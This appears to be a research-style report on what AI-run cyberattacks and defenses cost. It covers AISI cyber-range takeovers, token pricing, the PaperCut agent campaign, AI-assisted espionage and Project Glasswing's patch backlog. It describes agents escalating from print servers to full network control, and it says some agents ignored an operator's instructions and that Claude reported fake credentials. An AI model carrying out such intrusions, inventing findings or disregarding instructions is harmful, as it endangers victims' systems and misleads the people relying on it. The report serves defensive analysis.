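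The Last Ones is an easy target. It has no active defenders or defensive software, agents are not penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to full control. AISI's newer network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no built-in route. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

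GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*). Slower runs presumably cost more, so $50 probably understates the typical cost. But this figure is much less misleading than the $50 for the OpenBSD flaw, because there were no failed runs to pay for. Twelve straight successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, which would raise the cost per success by only 28 percent.

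For these tests, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. An attacker who uses the public versions has to get past those safeguards, and the $50 doesn't include the cost of doing so.

### The $12,500 estimate

After AISI's April report, people widely repeated a much higher price. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) used the 100-million-token budget to calculate that one Mythos Preview run cost $12,500, and argued from this that security was becoming a spending race. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this amounts to $125 per million tokens, the model's price for output (the text it writes). Input (the text it reads) cost $25 per million.

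An agent reads far more than it writes because it rereads the record of its work at each step. AI companies charge much less for input that the model has recently processed than for new input. For example, CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, lists GPT-6 Astra's prices per million tokens as $10 for new input, $1 for repeated input and $50 for output.

AISI's price of $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 works out to $0.85 per million. At the output rate of $25 per million, the same number of tokens would cost $2,500. The actual price is well below even the $5 rate for new input, which suggests that most of the tokens were repeated input.

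Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6, so a run with the same mix of tokens would have cost about $425. That is about $1,400 per completed takeover at April's success rate of 3 in 10, and about $700 at May's 6 in 10. Using Breunig's figure, a takeover at the April rate would cost nearly $42,000, about thirty times as much. The lower estimates are uncertain because models use different mixes of tokens and a model that finishes early uses fewer, but these differences are unlikely to account for so large a gap.

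### What a bigger budget buys

An attacker can also spend more on each run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If a budget of *T*₀ tokens gives a success rate of *p*₀, and each doubling adds *b*, then a budget of *T* tokens gives

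*p* = *p*₀ + *b* log₂(*T*/*T*₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. The budget has grown 25-fold, or by about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling has added 5.4 points. Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase. At $0.85 per million tokens, this is what a run would cost if the pattern continued far beyond the budgets AISI tested:

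| Tokens per run | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $1.70 | $34 |
| 50 million | 30% | $43 | $142 |
| 1.25 billion | 55% | $1,060 | $1,930 |

An attacker who makes only short runs will keep failing at some harder tasks, even though many short runs look better than one long run in the last column. The table's success rates are averages over many tasks, and short runs mostly solve the easy ones. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

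AISI found that the cost per success on difficult tasks falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker facing an unfamiliar network doesn't know which budget gives the lowest cost per success, and has to spend money to find out.

In the attack scenario The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Newer models improved results more. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Some models also stop benefiting from more tokens. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

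An attacker who can't break into a hard target today may do better to wait for the next model than to spend ten times as much on the current one. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

Some targets still have no measured price because the models tested on them haven't solved them. The security testing company Irregular runs models against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful runs cost much less. But most of the medium and hard targets remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest group.

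### A search that barely paid

These tests measure costs but not what an attacker would earn. An experiment on smart contracts measured both. A smart contract is a blockchain program that holds cryptocurrency and transfers it automatically, so a flaw in one can let a thief take it directly.

In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, in a simulation. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two exploitable contracts and took a simulated $3,694 from them, for a profit of $218.

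The search barely met the condition *pG* > *c*. The success rate *p* was 0.07 percent and the average gain *G* was $1,847, so each attempt earned $1.30 on average, against a cost *c* of $1.22. Both finds were needed to make a profit. Without the more valuable flaw, worth about $2,500, the search would have lost about $2,300. But that flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, more than five times the cost of the whole search, because the contract's market held more money then. In a larger set of known flaws, Xiao, Killian and colleagues found that the gain depended mainly on how much money a contract held, not on how complex the attack was.

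Other people were looking for the same flaws. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to steal about $1,000. A volunteer recovered the money involved in the first and returned it to its owners. If many attackers run the same kind of search, each can expect to find less.

Costs were falling too. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70 percent. A 70 percent cut in the total cost would have raised the profit from $218 to about $2,650. The actual saving might be smaller, because the 70 percent figure applies only to successful exploits, and most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

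### Falling prices and open-weight models

The strongest models have become cheaper as their abilities have grown. In April, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. By October, Crosley notes, Anthropic was charging $10 and $50 for its successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that took over Zero Energy, costs the same.

Models also do more with the same number of tokens. AISI estimates the longest task, measured in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

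AISI found in July that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and like Opus 4.5 from November on the simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few networks but many short tasks.

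In later results, the lag was at the short end of that range or slightly below it. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did, though in only one of ten runs. Crosley reports that GLM-5.3, which came out in August, built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a public test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a separate test, a researcher spent 20 minutes directing a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The model then worked for eight hours and turned a published fix for Chrome into a working set of exploits. This cost $20.40, but it was a single session, so the success rate is unknown.

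If open-weight models continue to lag behind closed ones by the same amount of time, they will be able to take over a network like Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps by closed ones. Safeguards on open-weight models do not reliably restrain people who can download and modify the models.

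### Costs that no test counts

The main measured prices cover different parts of an attack, so adding them up would not give the cost of a real one.

| Work | Test | Cost of model use | Success | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Carlini and colleagues: Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs | One serious flaw, several dozen other findings | Writing an exploit |
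| Writing exploits | Heelan: two models on QuickJS | About $30 per run | GPT-5.2 solved all six tasks | Finding the flaw, coping with larger programs |
| Writing exploits | Xiao and colleagues: Mythos Preview on Windows fixes | $15,700 | 8 of 21 flaws | Gaining user access, escaping detection |
| Taking over a network | AISI: The Last Ones | $85, $46 or $1.19 per run | No priced model finished | Getting in, facing active defenders |
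| Taking over a network | Antipov: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | About $50 for the fastest run | 12 of 12 | Slower runs, getting past safeguards |
| Stealing cryptocurrency | Xiao, Killian and colleagues: GPT-5 on smart contracts | $3,476 | 2 of 2,849 contracts | Competition, laundering |

When taking over a network costs $50 in tokens, the other costs of an attack could easily be larger. Researchers give the agent a target, suitable tools and an automatic check of whether it has succeeded, but a criminal has to find targets, set up the software that runs the agent, and get servers and accounts that investigators can't easily trace. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately also has to pay for the hardware.

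The risk of detection also adds to the cost of an attack, but by an amount that is harder to estimate. Heelan points out that an agent writing an exploit offline can fail as often as its budget allows, but one wrong action inside a live network can get it thrown out and ruin the operation. In an AISI exercise that Crosley describes, a model found a five-step attack on a copy of the institute's research platform for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the model's activity, while a more advanced one identified some of it as abnormal. Against the more advanced system, an attacker might have to work more slowly or start again from new servers.

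Turning access into money also has a cost, which Herley stressed. The gains in the smart-contract experiment were valued at market prices, as if the thief could keep everything. A real thief has to hide where the cryptocurrency came from, and cheaper language-model tokens do little to reduce that expense.

An attack that takes over a network may still earn nothing. The network may hold no valuable data, or the victim may restore its files from a backup and refuse to pay. If each takeover used $50 of tokens and only one in 50 brought in any money, the attacker would spend $2,500 on tokens per paying victim, not including the costs of servers, detection and money laundering.

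## What have AI-run attacks achieved in practice?

The fullest public record of AI agents attacking real organizations, rather than test targets chosen by researchers, comes from a campaign in August and September 2026 against PaperCut, printer-management software used by schools, universities and companies. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attacks through a network of sensors, counted how many victims the attacker reached at each stage. The count shows where a cheap attack succeeded and where it stalled, but not whether the attacker made any money.

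### The PaperCut campaign

On August 27, PaperCut warned its customers about two serious flaws and released emergency patches. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026). Researchers at the security company watchTowr found a way around the first patch, so PaperCut had to issue a second.

The operator that GreyNoise tracked, who probably spoke Russian, started late, setting up an empty workspace on August 31, when the flaws were already N-days. The operator then ran hundreds of AI agents in Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. The agents used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

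Three hours and 55 minutes later, the agents broke into a server in Australia, their first real victim. They had full control of that organization's network a little over two hours later. The mass attack began the next morning and reached 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2, the agents had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries.

Breaking into a print server gains an attacker little by itself, so the agents went on to look for credentials, such as passwords, and then for the more sensitive secrets that Windows uses to check identities. Their final goal was the administrator account that controls every machine on a network.

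| Stage | Victims | Share of previous stage | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server | 440 | – | 100% |
| Took credentials | 280 | 64% | 64% |
| Took system or domain secrets | 147 | 53% | 33% |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 8% | 3% |

Some of the steep drop at the last stage may reflect the operator's choices rather than a limit on what the agents could do. GreyNoise reports that the operator did not follow up every break-in promptly, which explains why some takeovers were delayed by several days. The takeovers themselves took the agents between 5 and 144 minutes. Eight of the takeovers were among the 78 organizations the agents reached in the first hour of the mass attack, and at most four were among the hundreds they reached later. Either the agents took over the easiest networks first or the operator lost track of the rest.

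Ordinary defenses also stopped many attempts. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* explains 291 failures using working files that the operator left on a publicly accessible server. In 161 cases the exploit produced no sign that it had worked, and in 56 the target server rejected a change the exploit needed. In another 60, the agents could run commands but could not create an administrator account, often because Windows refused permission or the network's central server was unreachable. The other 14 were mostly timeouts. Few of these causes suggest that a person noticed the attack and responded.

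The operator's software could attack 200 targets at once and retry failed attacks for up to 100 rounds, so a server that withstood one attempt could soon face another. Between rounds, the agents noted why attempts had failed and what to change. One correction let them finish their work on eight more victims.

The number of successful attacks depends on how success is defined. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, which the security company Hunt.io published in October, reports 2,165 logged attempts but only five confirmed interactive sessions, in which the operator could type commands on the victim's machine. GreyNoise reported 440 break-ins, so the logs probably cover only some of the operator's tools, or success was defined more strictly in them. The same files listed 45 victims whose networks the operator could still reach.

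Accounts of the human role differ in emphasis. In SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, GreyNoise says that agents carried out the overwhelming majority of tasks autonomously, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint Cyber says that the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation, and that AI mattered most because it reduced the human effort of research, debugging and retrying. Both accounts could be right if a person made a few important decisions and left the rest to the agents.

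The agents didn't always follow instructions. The operator told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 victims were in those countries. GreyNoise could not explain why. If the operator wanted to avoid trouble with the police there, such mistakes are a risk of using agents, in addition to the price of tokens.

Nobody has published what the operator paid, but a generous estimate of the token cost is about $4,900, or $11 per server and $400 per network under full control. This assumes that the agents used 100 million tokens on each of the 4,107 addresses in the longest target list that Blackpoint Cyber describes, at AISI's figure of $1.19 per 100 million tokens for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The real cost was probably much lower, because simple scanning programs ruled out unsuitable targets before the agents used many tokens on them.

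These prices cover only gaining access, and an attacker still has to make money from it. GreyNoise could not tell whether the operator meant to steal data, deploy ransomware or pass the access to someone else. The victims were not an obviously rich group. Nearly half were in education, which probably reflects who buys PaperCut, and only six were in finance or insurance. The operator did not gain full control of any of those six.

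### Spies, amateurs and a record theft

The first well-documented AI-run campaign was espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group working for the Chinese state used the company's model Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of intrusions succeeded. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

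Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. CERT-EU's point that attackers need no quality control applies less to spying than to writing exploits, because a person may have to judge whether a stolen document matters.

In early 2026, an attacker with little skill used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within six weeks, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group, got in without exploiting any software flaw in the firewalls, because their owners had left the login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check.

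The attacker used at least two commercial AI services for everything from planning the attacks to writing the tools. With their help, the attacker copied the network's complete database of credentials in several organizations. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which is often a preparation for ransomware, but AWS does not report any ransom. AI increased the scale of the attacks far more than the attacker's skill, and the attacker repeatedly failed against well-maintained systems and moved on to easier ones.

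An agent working alone did worse. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the records of a hacker in China who gave an agent a broad task in May 2026. The agent looked for publicly known flaws, chose the most promising and searched for systems that had them. It didn't break into any of them because every vulnerable system it found had settings that blocked the attack, such as a required login. The same hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

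This agent also ran on a DeepSeek model, so the model alone probably doesn't explain why the PaperCut campaign succeeded. The PaperCut flaws let an attacker gain access without logging in, and the PaperCut operator had already picked a target known to be vulnerable. A capable person can give a mediocre agent both advantages.

AI played a different part in the largest theft, in which thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, after months of infiltration, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance says the thieves used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's own AI tools, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor.

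The Binance theft is weak evidence that cheap agents cause huge losses, because the published account describes patient human deception and the AI tool it mentions belonged to the victim. The theft is better evidence that a company's AI tools can give an intruder a new way to reach valuable systems. By mid-November, the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the money, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

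| Case | Who did the work | What the attackers reached | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut (GreyNoise) | Hundreds of agents under one operator | 440 servers, 12 whole networks | None known |
| Espionage (Anthropic) | AI, 80 to 90 percent | A handful of about 30 targets | Not the aim |
| FortiGate (AWS) | A low-skilled attacker with AI help throughout | Over 600 firewalls, several whole networks | None known |
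| Hacker in China (Unit 42) | An agent alone | No victims | None |
| Hacker in China (Unit 42) | The same hacker by hand | Data from 3 organizations, commands on 11 systems | None known |
| Binance (Constantin) | People, using the victim's AI tool | One exchange | $6.34 billion stolen, $2.7 billion frozen |

The public record probably overrepresents careless attackers. Investigators learned so much about the PaperCut, FortiGate and Chinese cases because the attackers' files were left open to the internet. In the Chinese case, the agent exposed the files by mistake. Anthropic saw the espionage campaign because the spies used its model, and would have seen nothing if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers. Competent attackers who run models that way may be getting better results than any of these cases suggest.

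### Have cheaper attacks meant more harm?

These cases show that agents can get attackers a lot of access for little money. Determining whether total harm has grown would require comparing the number of attacks, the share of victims who pay, and criminals' earnings before and after agents became capable. So far, the available figures are only good enough for a rough comparison.

Worldwide ransomware activity rose 23 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the security company NCC Group (THE Journal, *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3*, 2026). This was the first full quarter after Mythos Preview appeared in April, so the timing is consistent with an effect of AI. But ransomware also surged before agents could run attacks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a record in February 2025, seven months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign.

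A rise in one quarter may also come from a few good exploits. A panelist in the Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, a study of what limits the number of attacks, describes how ransomware spikes when a cheap exploit appears. Criminals scan the internet, attack everyone who is vulnerable and run out of victims within a couple of weeks. Counts of ransomware victims may also miss those who pay at once, because the counts usually rely on the names that gangs publish to pressure victims.

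Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime center rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average increase of 38 percent a year. Much of this is fraud that involves no break-in, and the increase began before capable chatbots existed. The 2025 total predates the models that wrote exploits and took over test networks in 2026, so it can serve as a baseline, but the 2026 total will not be available until 2027.

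Even then, the Binance theft could distort the comparison, because it alone equals 30 percent of all the losses reported to the FBI for 2025. Anyone adding up the cryptocurrency stolen in 2026 will have to exclude it to see whether ordinary attacks have become more harmful.

The harm from a break-in also comes later than the break-in itself. Ransomware gangs can spend weeks or months inside a network before they encrypt anything, according to SiliconANGLE. If someone bought access to the PaperCut victims' networks in September, the first ransom demands might not appear in any count until the end of the year.

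It is also hard to tell which attacks AI ran. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack on a group of British schools, investigated by the security company Bitdefender. When a command failed, the attacker tried again 40 to 101 seconds later, however much of the command had been rewritten, but took minutes to move to a new task. Baciu infers that a person chose the tasks and a language model handled the retries. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it can't say which model this was or whether a person was copying commands back and forth.

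Most investigations will not look this closely. The same label can also cover very different attacks. Baciu distinguishes attacks in which AI wrote the malware, those in which it helped people build tools, and those in which it ran the intrusion. IBM's claim that one in four malicious breaches is "AI-enabled" would mean something quite different in each case.

Better attribution alone wouldn't show how much harm AI adds, because a gang that replaces its junior hackers with agents and attacks the same number of victims raises the share of AI-run attacks without adding any harm. Measuring AI's effect also requires an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without it. The available evidence, a 23 percent rise in one quarter and annual loss figures that end in 2025, can't rule out either a substantial effect or no effect.

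### Do exploits cause attacks?

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argues against expecting a sudden surge in attacks. Saxe was responding to predictions that attacks would grow exponentially because Claude Mythos finds so many flaws. Saxe points out that, by the same reasoning, convincing artificial voices and chatbots that write like people should each have caused a flood of scams. Both tools are now nearly free and need no special skill, but criminals have adopted them far more gradually than that reasoning implied.

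Saxe argues that attackers start from a goal and take the easiest route to it. Most can already get what they want with simple phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws, so a better way of finding new flaws helps few of them. The useful questions are which groups of attackers lacked the ability to find new flaws, and what they would do with it.

A reader replied to Saxe with the FBI totals as evidence that the flood of fraud had arrived. A fivefold rise is hard to call gradual, but Saxe's point is about cause, and the totals don't show how much of the rise would have happened without AI. The FortiGate campaign fits Saxe's account well, since weak passwords were enough to break into 600 devices. PaperCut fits less well because the agents developed an exploit, although other attackers had already exploited the same flaws.

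The Golden Gate Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of an attack. Even a simple phishing attack includes finding targets, writing the emails, using the stolen credentials and laundering the money. If AI automates one step, the others still limit the attacker. Automating a step that was already easy changes almost nothing. More attacks also lead to more detection and a stronger response, and make good targets harder to find.

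The PaperCut campaign shows this last effect. The agents made their final recorded break-in on September 2, one day after the mass attack began. Attacking faster used up the supply of vulnerable servers sooner without adding to it. AI would add victims mainly by letting attackers reach servers before their owners install the patch, and by making it worthwhile to exploit many more flaws.

The main reply to both arguments is that agents no longer automate just one step. Suppose a gang has *H* hours of skilled labor, each attack needs *h* hours, and agents take over a share *s* of the work. The gang can then carry out

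*H* / (*h*(1 − *s*))

attacks. If exploit writing is 10 percent of the labor and agents do all of it, the gang can carry out only 11 percent more attacks, which supports Saxe. If agents do 80 to 90 percent of everything, as Anthropic estimated for the spies, the same gang can carry out 5 to 10 times as many. The Golden Gate Institute allows for this. It expects the largest effect when AI can handle all the steps that limit a given kind of attack.

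The formula assumes that labor is the only limit. If a gang can launder the proceeds of only 20 attacks a year, it has little reason to carry out 200. Herley's supply of money mules was a limit of this kind, and language models don't make more people willing to lend criminals their bank accounts.

The Binance theft gives mixed evidence on laundering. The freezes stopped about 43 percent of the stolen money, which suggests that cashing out is still difficult. But *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that about $3.6 billion was not frozen and that TraderTraitor was still laundering it in mid-November. Several security firms told reporters that the thieves were using new, automated methods. A theft this large also attracts unusual attention from police and exchanges, so a gang that collects modest ransoms in cryptocurrency may have much less trouble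 laundering them.

The PaperCut operator seems to have lacked the capacity to follow up on its break-ins. It had secrets from 147 victims, full control of only 12 networks and unused access to many others. An agent that could sort the victims by value, finish the takeovers and negotiate ransoms would have helped much more than additional exploits, which would have added to the backlog. In the attack on the British schools, a model may already have done part of that later work, with a person still choosing each task.

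## What do fixing flaws and watching for intruders cost?

Because of the PaperCut campaign, everyone who ran the software had to install two patches and check whether an intruder had already been inside, including organizations that the operator never reached.

Most of the cost of defense is labor. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* puts the full cost of a security engineer at about $150,000 a year, or $72 an hour. An hour of that engineer's time costs nearly as much as a long run of an attacking agent, which AISI calculated at $85.

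### From a report to a fix

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes what happens when someone reports a flaw in it. Stenberg leads the project.

The first step is to confirm the flaw. Someone on curl's security team, which had seven members in 2025, usually replies to a report within an hour. Several members then work out whether the problem is real and whether it affects security, which takes hours to days. At $72 an hour, a report that occupies one person for four hours costs $288, and one that occupies three people for two working days costs about $3,500. Much open-source work is voluntary, so these sums are often the value of donated time rather than money spent.

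Once the curl team has confirmed a flaw, writing the fix is usually quick, according to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Testing and release mostly add waiting time. curl publishes a new version every eight weeks, so users may wait up to that long for the fix to a minor flaw. The team also writes an advisory that explains the flaw and lists the affected versions, and warns operating system makers about a week before the release.

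In the process Stenberg described in 2025, curl's team added the fix for a minor flaw to the public code well before the release, without mentioning security. The team held back fixes for serious flaws until about 48 hours before the release. Publishing minor fixes early relied on attackers not noticing which of many routine changes repaired a vulnerability. That protection is weaker against an AI agent that can read every change to a program.

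### False reports, then too many true ones

AI first made confirming flaws more work by producing false reports. Some reports to curl described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened, and the team had to check them before rejecting them. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, to remove the incentive to submit false ones.

False reports had almost disappeared by the spring, Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026), but the workload grew because accurate reports take longer to handle and there were many more of them. In September 2025 curl received three or four security reports a week. By May 2026 it received more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. For several days in October it received about ten a day, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At four hours each, ten reports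 a day would keep five people busy full time.

The team responded by accepting no vulnerability reports in July, to limit its workload. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the result as almost entirely good. No emergency arose and no paying customer suffered. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained an advantage, though he couldn't yet know. A month without an emergency is weak evidence either way, because an unreported flaw can go unnoticed for years.

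Since October 26, people who find a flaw of low or medium severity in curl have had to report it in public (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). This lets outsiders help with the work, but attackers can read the reports before a fix exists. The risk is probably small for curl, because only two of about 80 flaws confirmed over roughly five years rated above medium. A project whose typical flaw is more dangerous would take a much larger risk by doing the same.

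Companies that scan their own code face a similar sorting problem. Contrast Security used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run a simple scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. Checking all 3,560 findings at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, some 400 times the price of the scan.

That ratio is close to a worst case. Contrast Security sells a different kind of security tool and used a modest model, and few companies would check every finding. Checking only the 1,000 rated high severity would cost $36,000. A more elaborate scan with specialized agents produced better findings, but Contrast Security estimated that running it on the whole program would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model use. The remaining human work would bring the total to between $65,000 and $150,000. In this test, paying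 for more computation replaced some of the labor without clearly reducing the total cost.

A defender who scans once may also miss what an attacker's scan finds. Contrast Security ran the simple scan three times on a smaller program, and only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings appeared every time. This gives some support to Lohn's argument that a weaker attacking agent can find an opening that a better defending agent missed. However, many of the findings were false, and real flaws may turn up more consistently across scans than false ones.

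### Project Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing is the largest test of whether defenders can keep up. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 with a group of large technology companies. Its partners use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, and reports flaws to the maintainers.

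In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that the company had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software, of which maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some patches had gone uncounted because nobody announced them, and the people who write patches were already overloaded. It also said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

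Later counts help to separate these reasons. The May figures for flaws of all severities come from the same update and from a mailing list message that quoted Anthropic's public dashboard (Openwall, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard's latest version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
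| Reviewed by outside security firms | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. By late August, the 90-day period had ended for every flaw reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of them. Uncounted patches may explain part of the shortfall, but the early date of the May count no longer explains it.

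Not every flaw passes through the table's rows in order. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers without outside review. The outside firms had confirmed thousands of flaws that nobody had reported yet, partly because writing the reports also takes labor. The "confirmed" row includes flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers will choose not to fix. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates from the November count of reported flaws, so that count understates how many reports maintainers received.

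VulnCheck's critical analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted just 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. The ledger identifies a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the gap between 217 and 629. By either count, Claude found flaws far faster than people fixed them.

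VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, also doubts that the flaws matter much. Of 442 published vulnerabilities that it attributes to Anthropic, it knows of two that attackers have exploited. The rate could be low because most of the flaws are minor, or because maintainers patched the dangerous ones before attackers could use them.

Companies that repair their own software have done better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies having paid staff with authority over the code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

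Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than the open-source scans did. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This count does not show how many were fixed.

Anthropic's spending also went mainly toward model use. At the launch, it committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Partners can use the credits to fix flaws as well as find them, but the credits don't pay maintainers to check the results.

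### What counts as a vulnerability?

By October, Anthropic's human reviewers had become a bottleneck. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic offered projects the option of receiving findings without human review. This is faster, but it shifts the work of confirming flaws from Anthropic to the maintainers.

curl signed up and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. In that last case, the suggested repair would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

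Anthropic reports that outside firms confirm 94 percent of the findings they review, while the curl project confirmed 11 percent. The two figures are more compatible than they look, because 41 of the 45 curl reports, or 91 percent, identified something wrong with the code if ordinary bugs are counted. The model was good at finding errors but poor at judging whether an attacker could use them. The samples also differ, since curl is among the most closely examined programs in the world and the project has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

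A defender can calculate a cost per confirmed flaw, just as an attacker can calculate a cost per success. If each of the 45 reports took four hours to assess, the team spent 180 hours to confirm five vulnerabilities, or 36 hours (about $2,600) each. That is slightly more than Mythos Preview's price for a Windows exploit. The team also got 36 other bug reports, but Stenberg notes that such bugs are often ones no user has run into. Thirteen days after the email arrived, 11 of the reported problems were still unfixed.

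### Installing a fix on 2,000 machines

Many targets run the same software, so an attacker whose exploit works on one can usually reuse it on the next for little more than the cost of delivering it. A fix is just as easy to copy, and automatic updates install it on phones and web browsers for almost nothing. In a company, the main expense is checking that the fix doesn't disrupt its own combination of programs and equipment, which nobody else can fully test. Every company has to do this work because none knows in advance which companies attackers will target.

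Suppose a company has to patch one flaw on 2,000 Windows machines. The hours below are illustrative, and the hourly cost of $72 is Contrast Security's figure.

| Step | Illustrative hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the flaw matters and list the affected machines | 8 | $576 |
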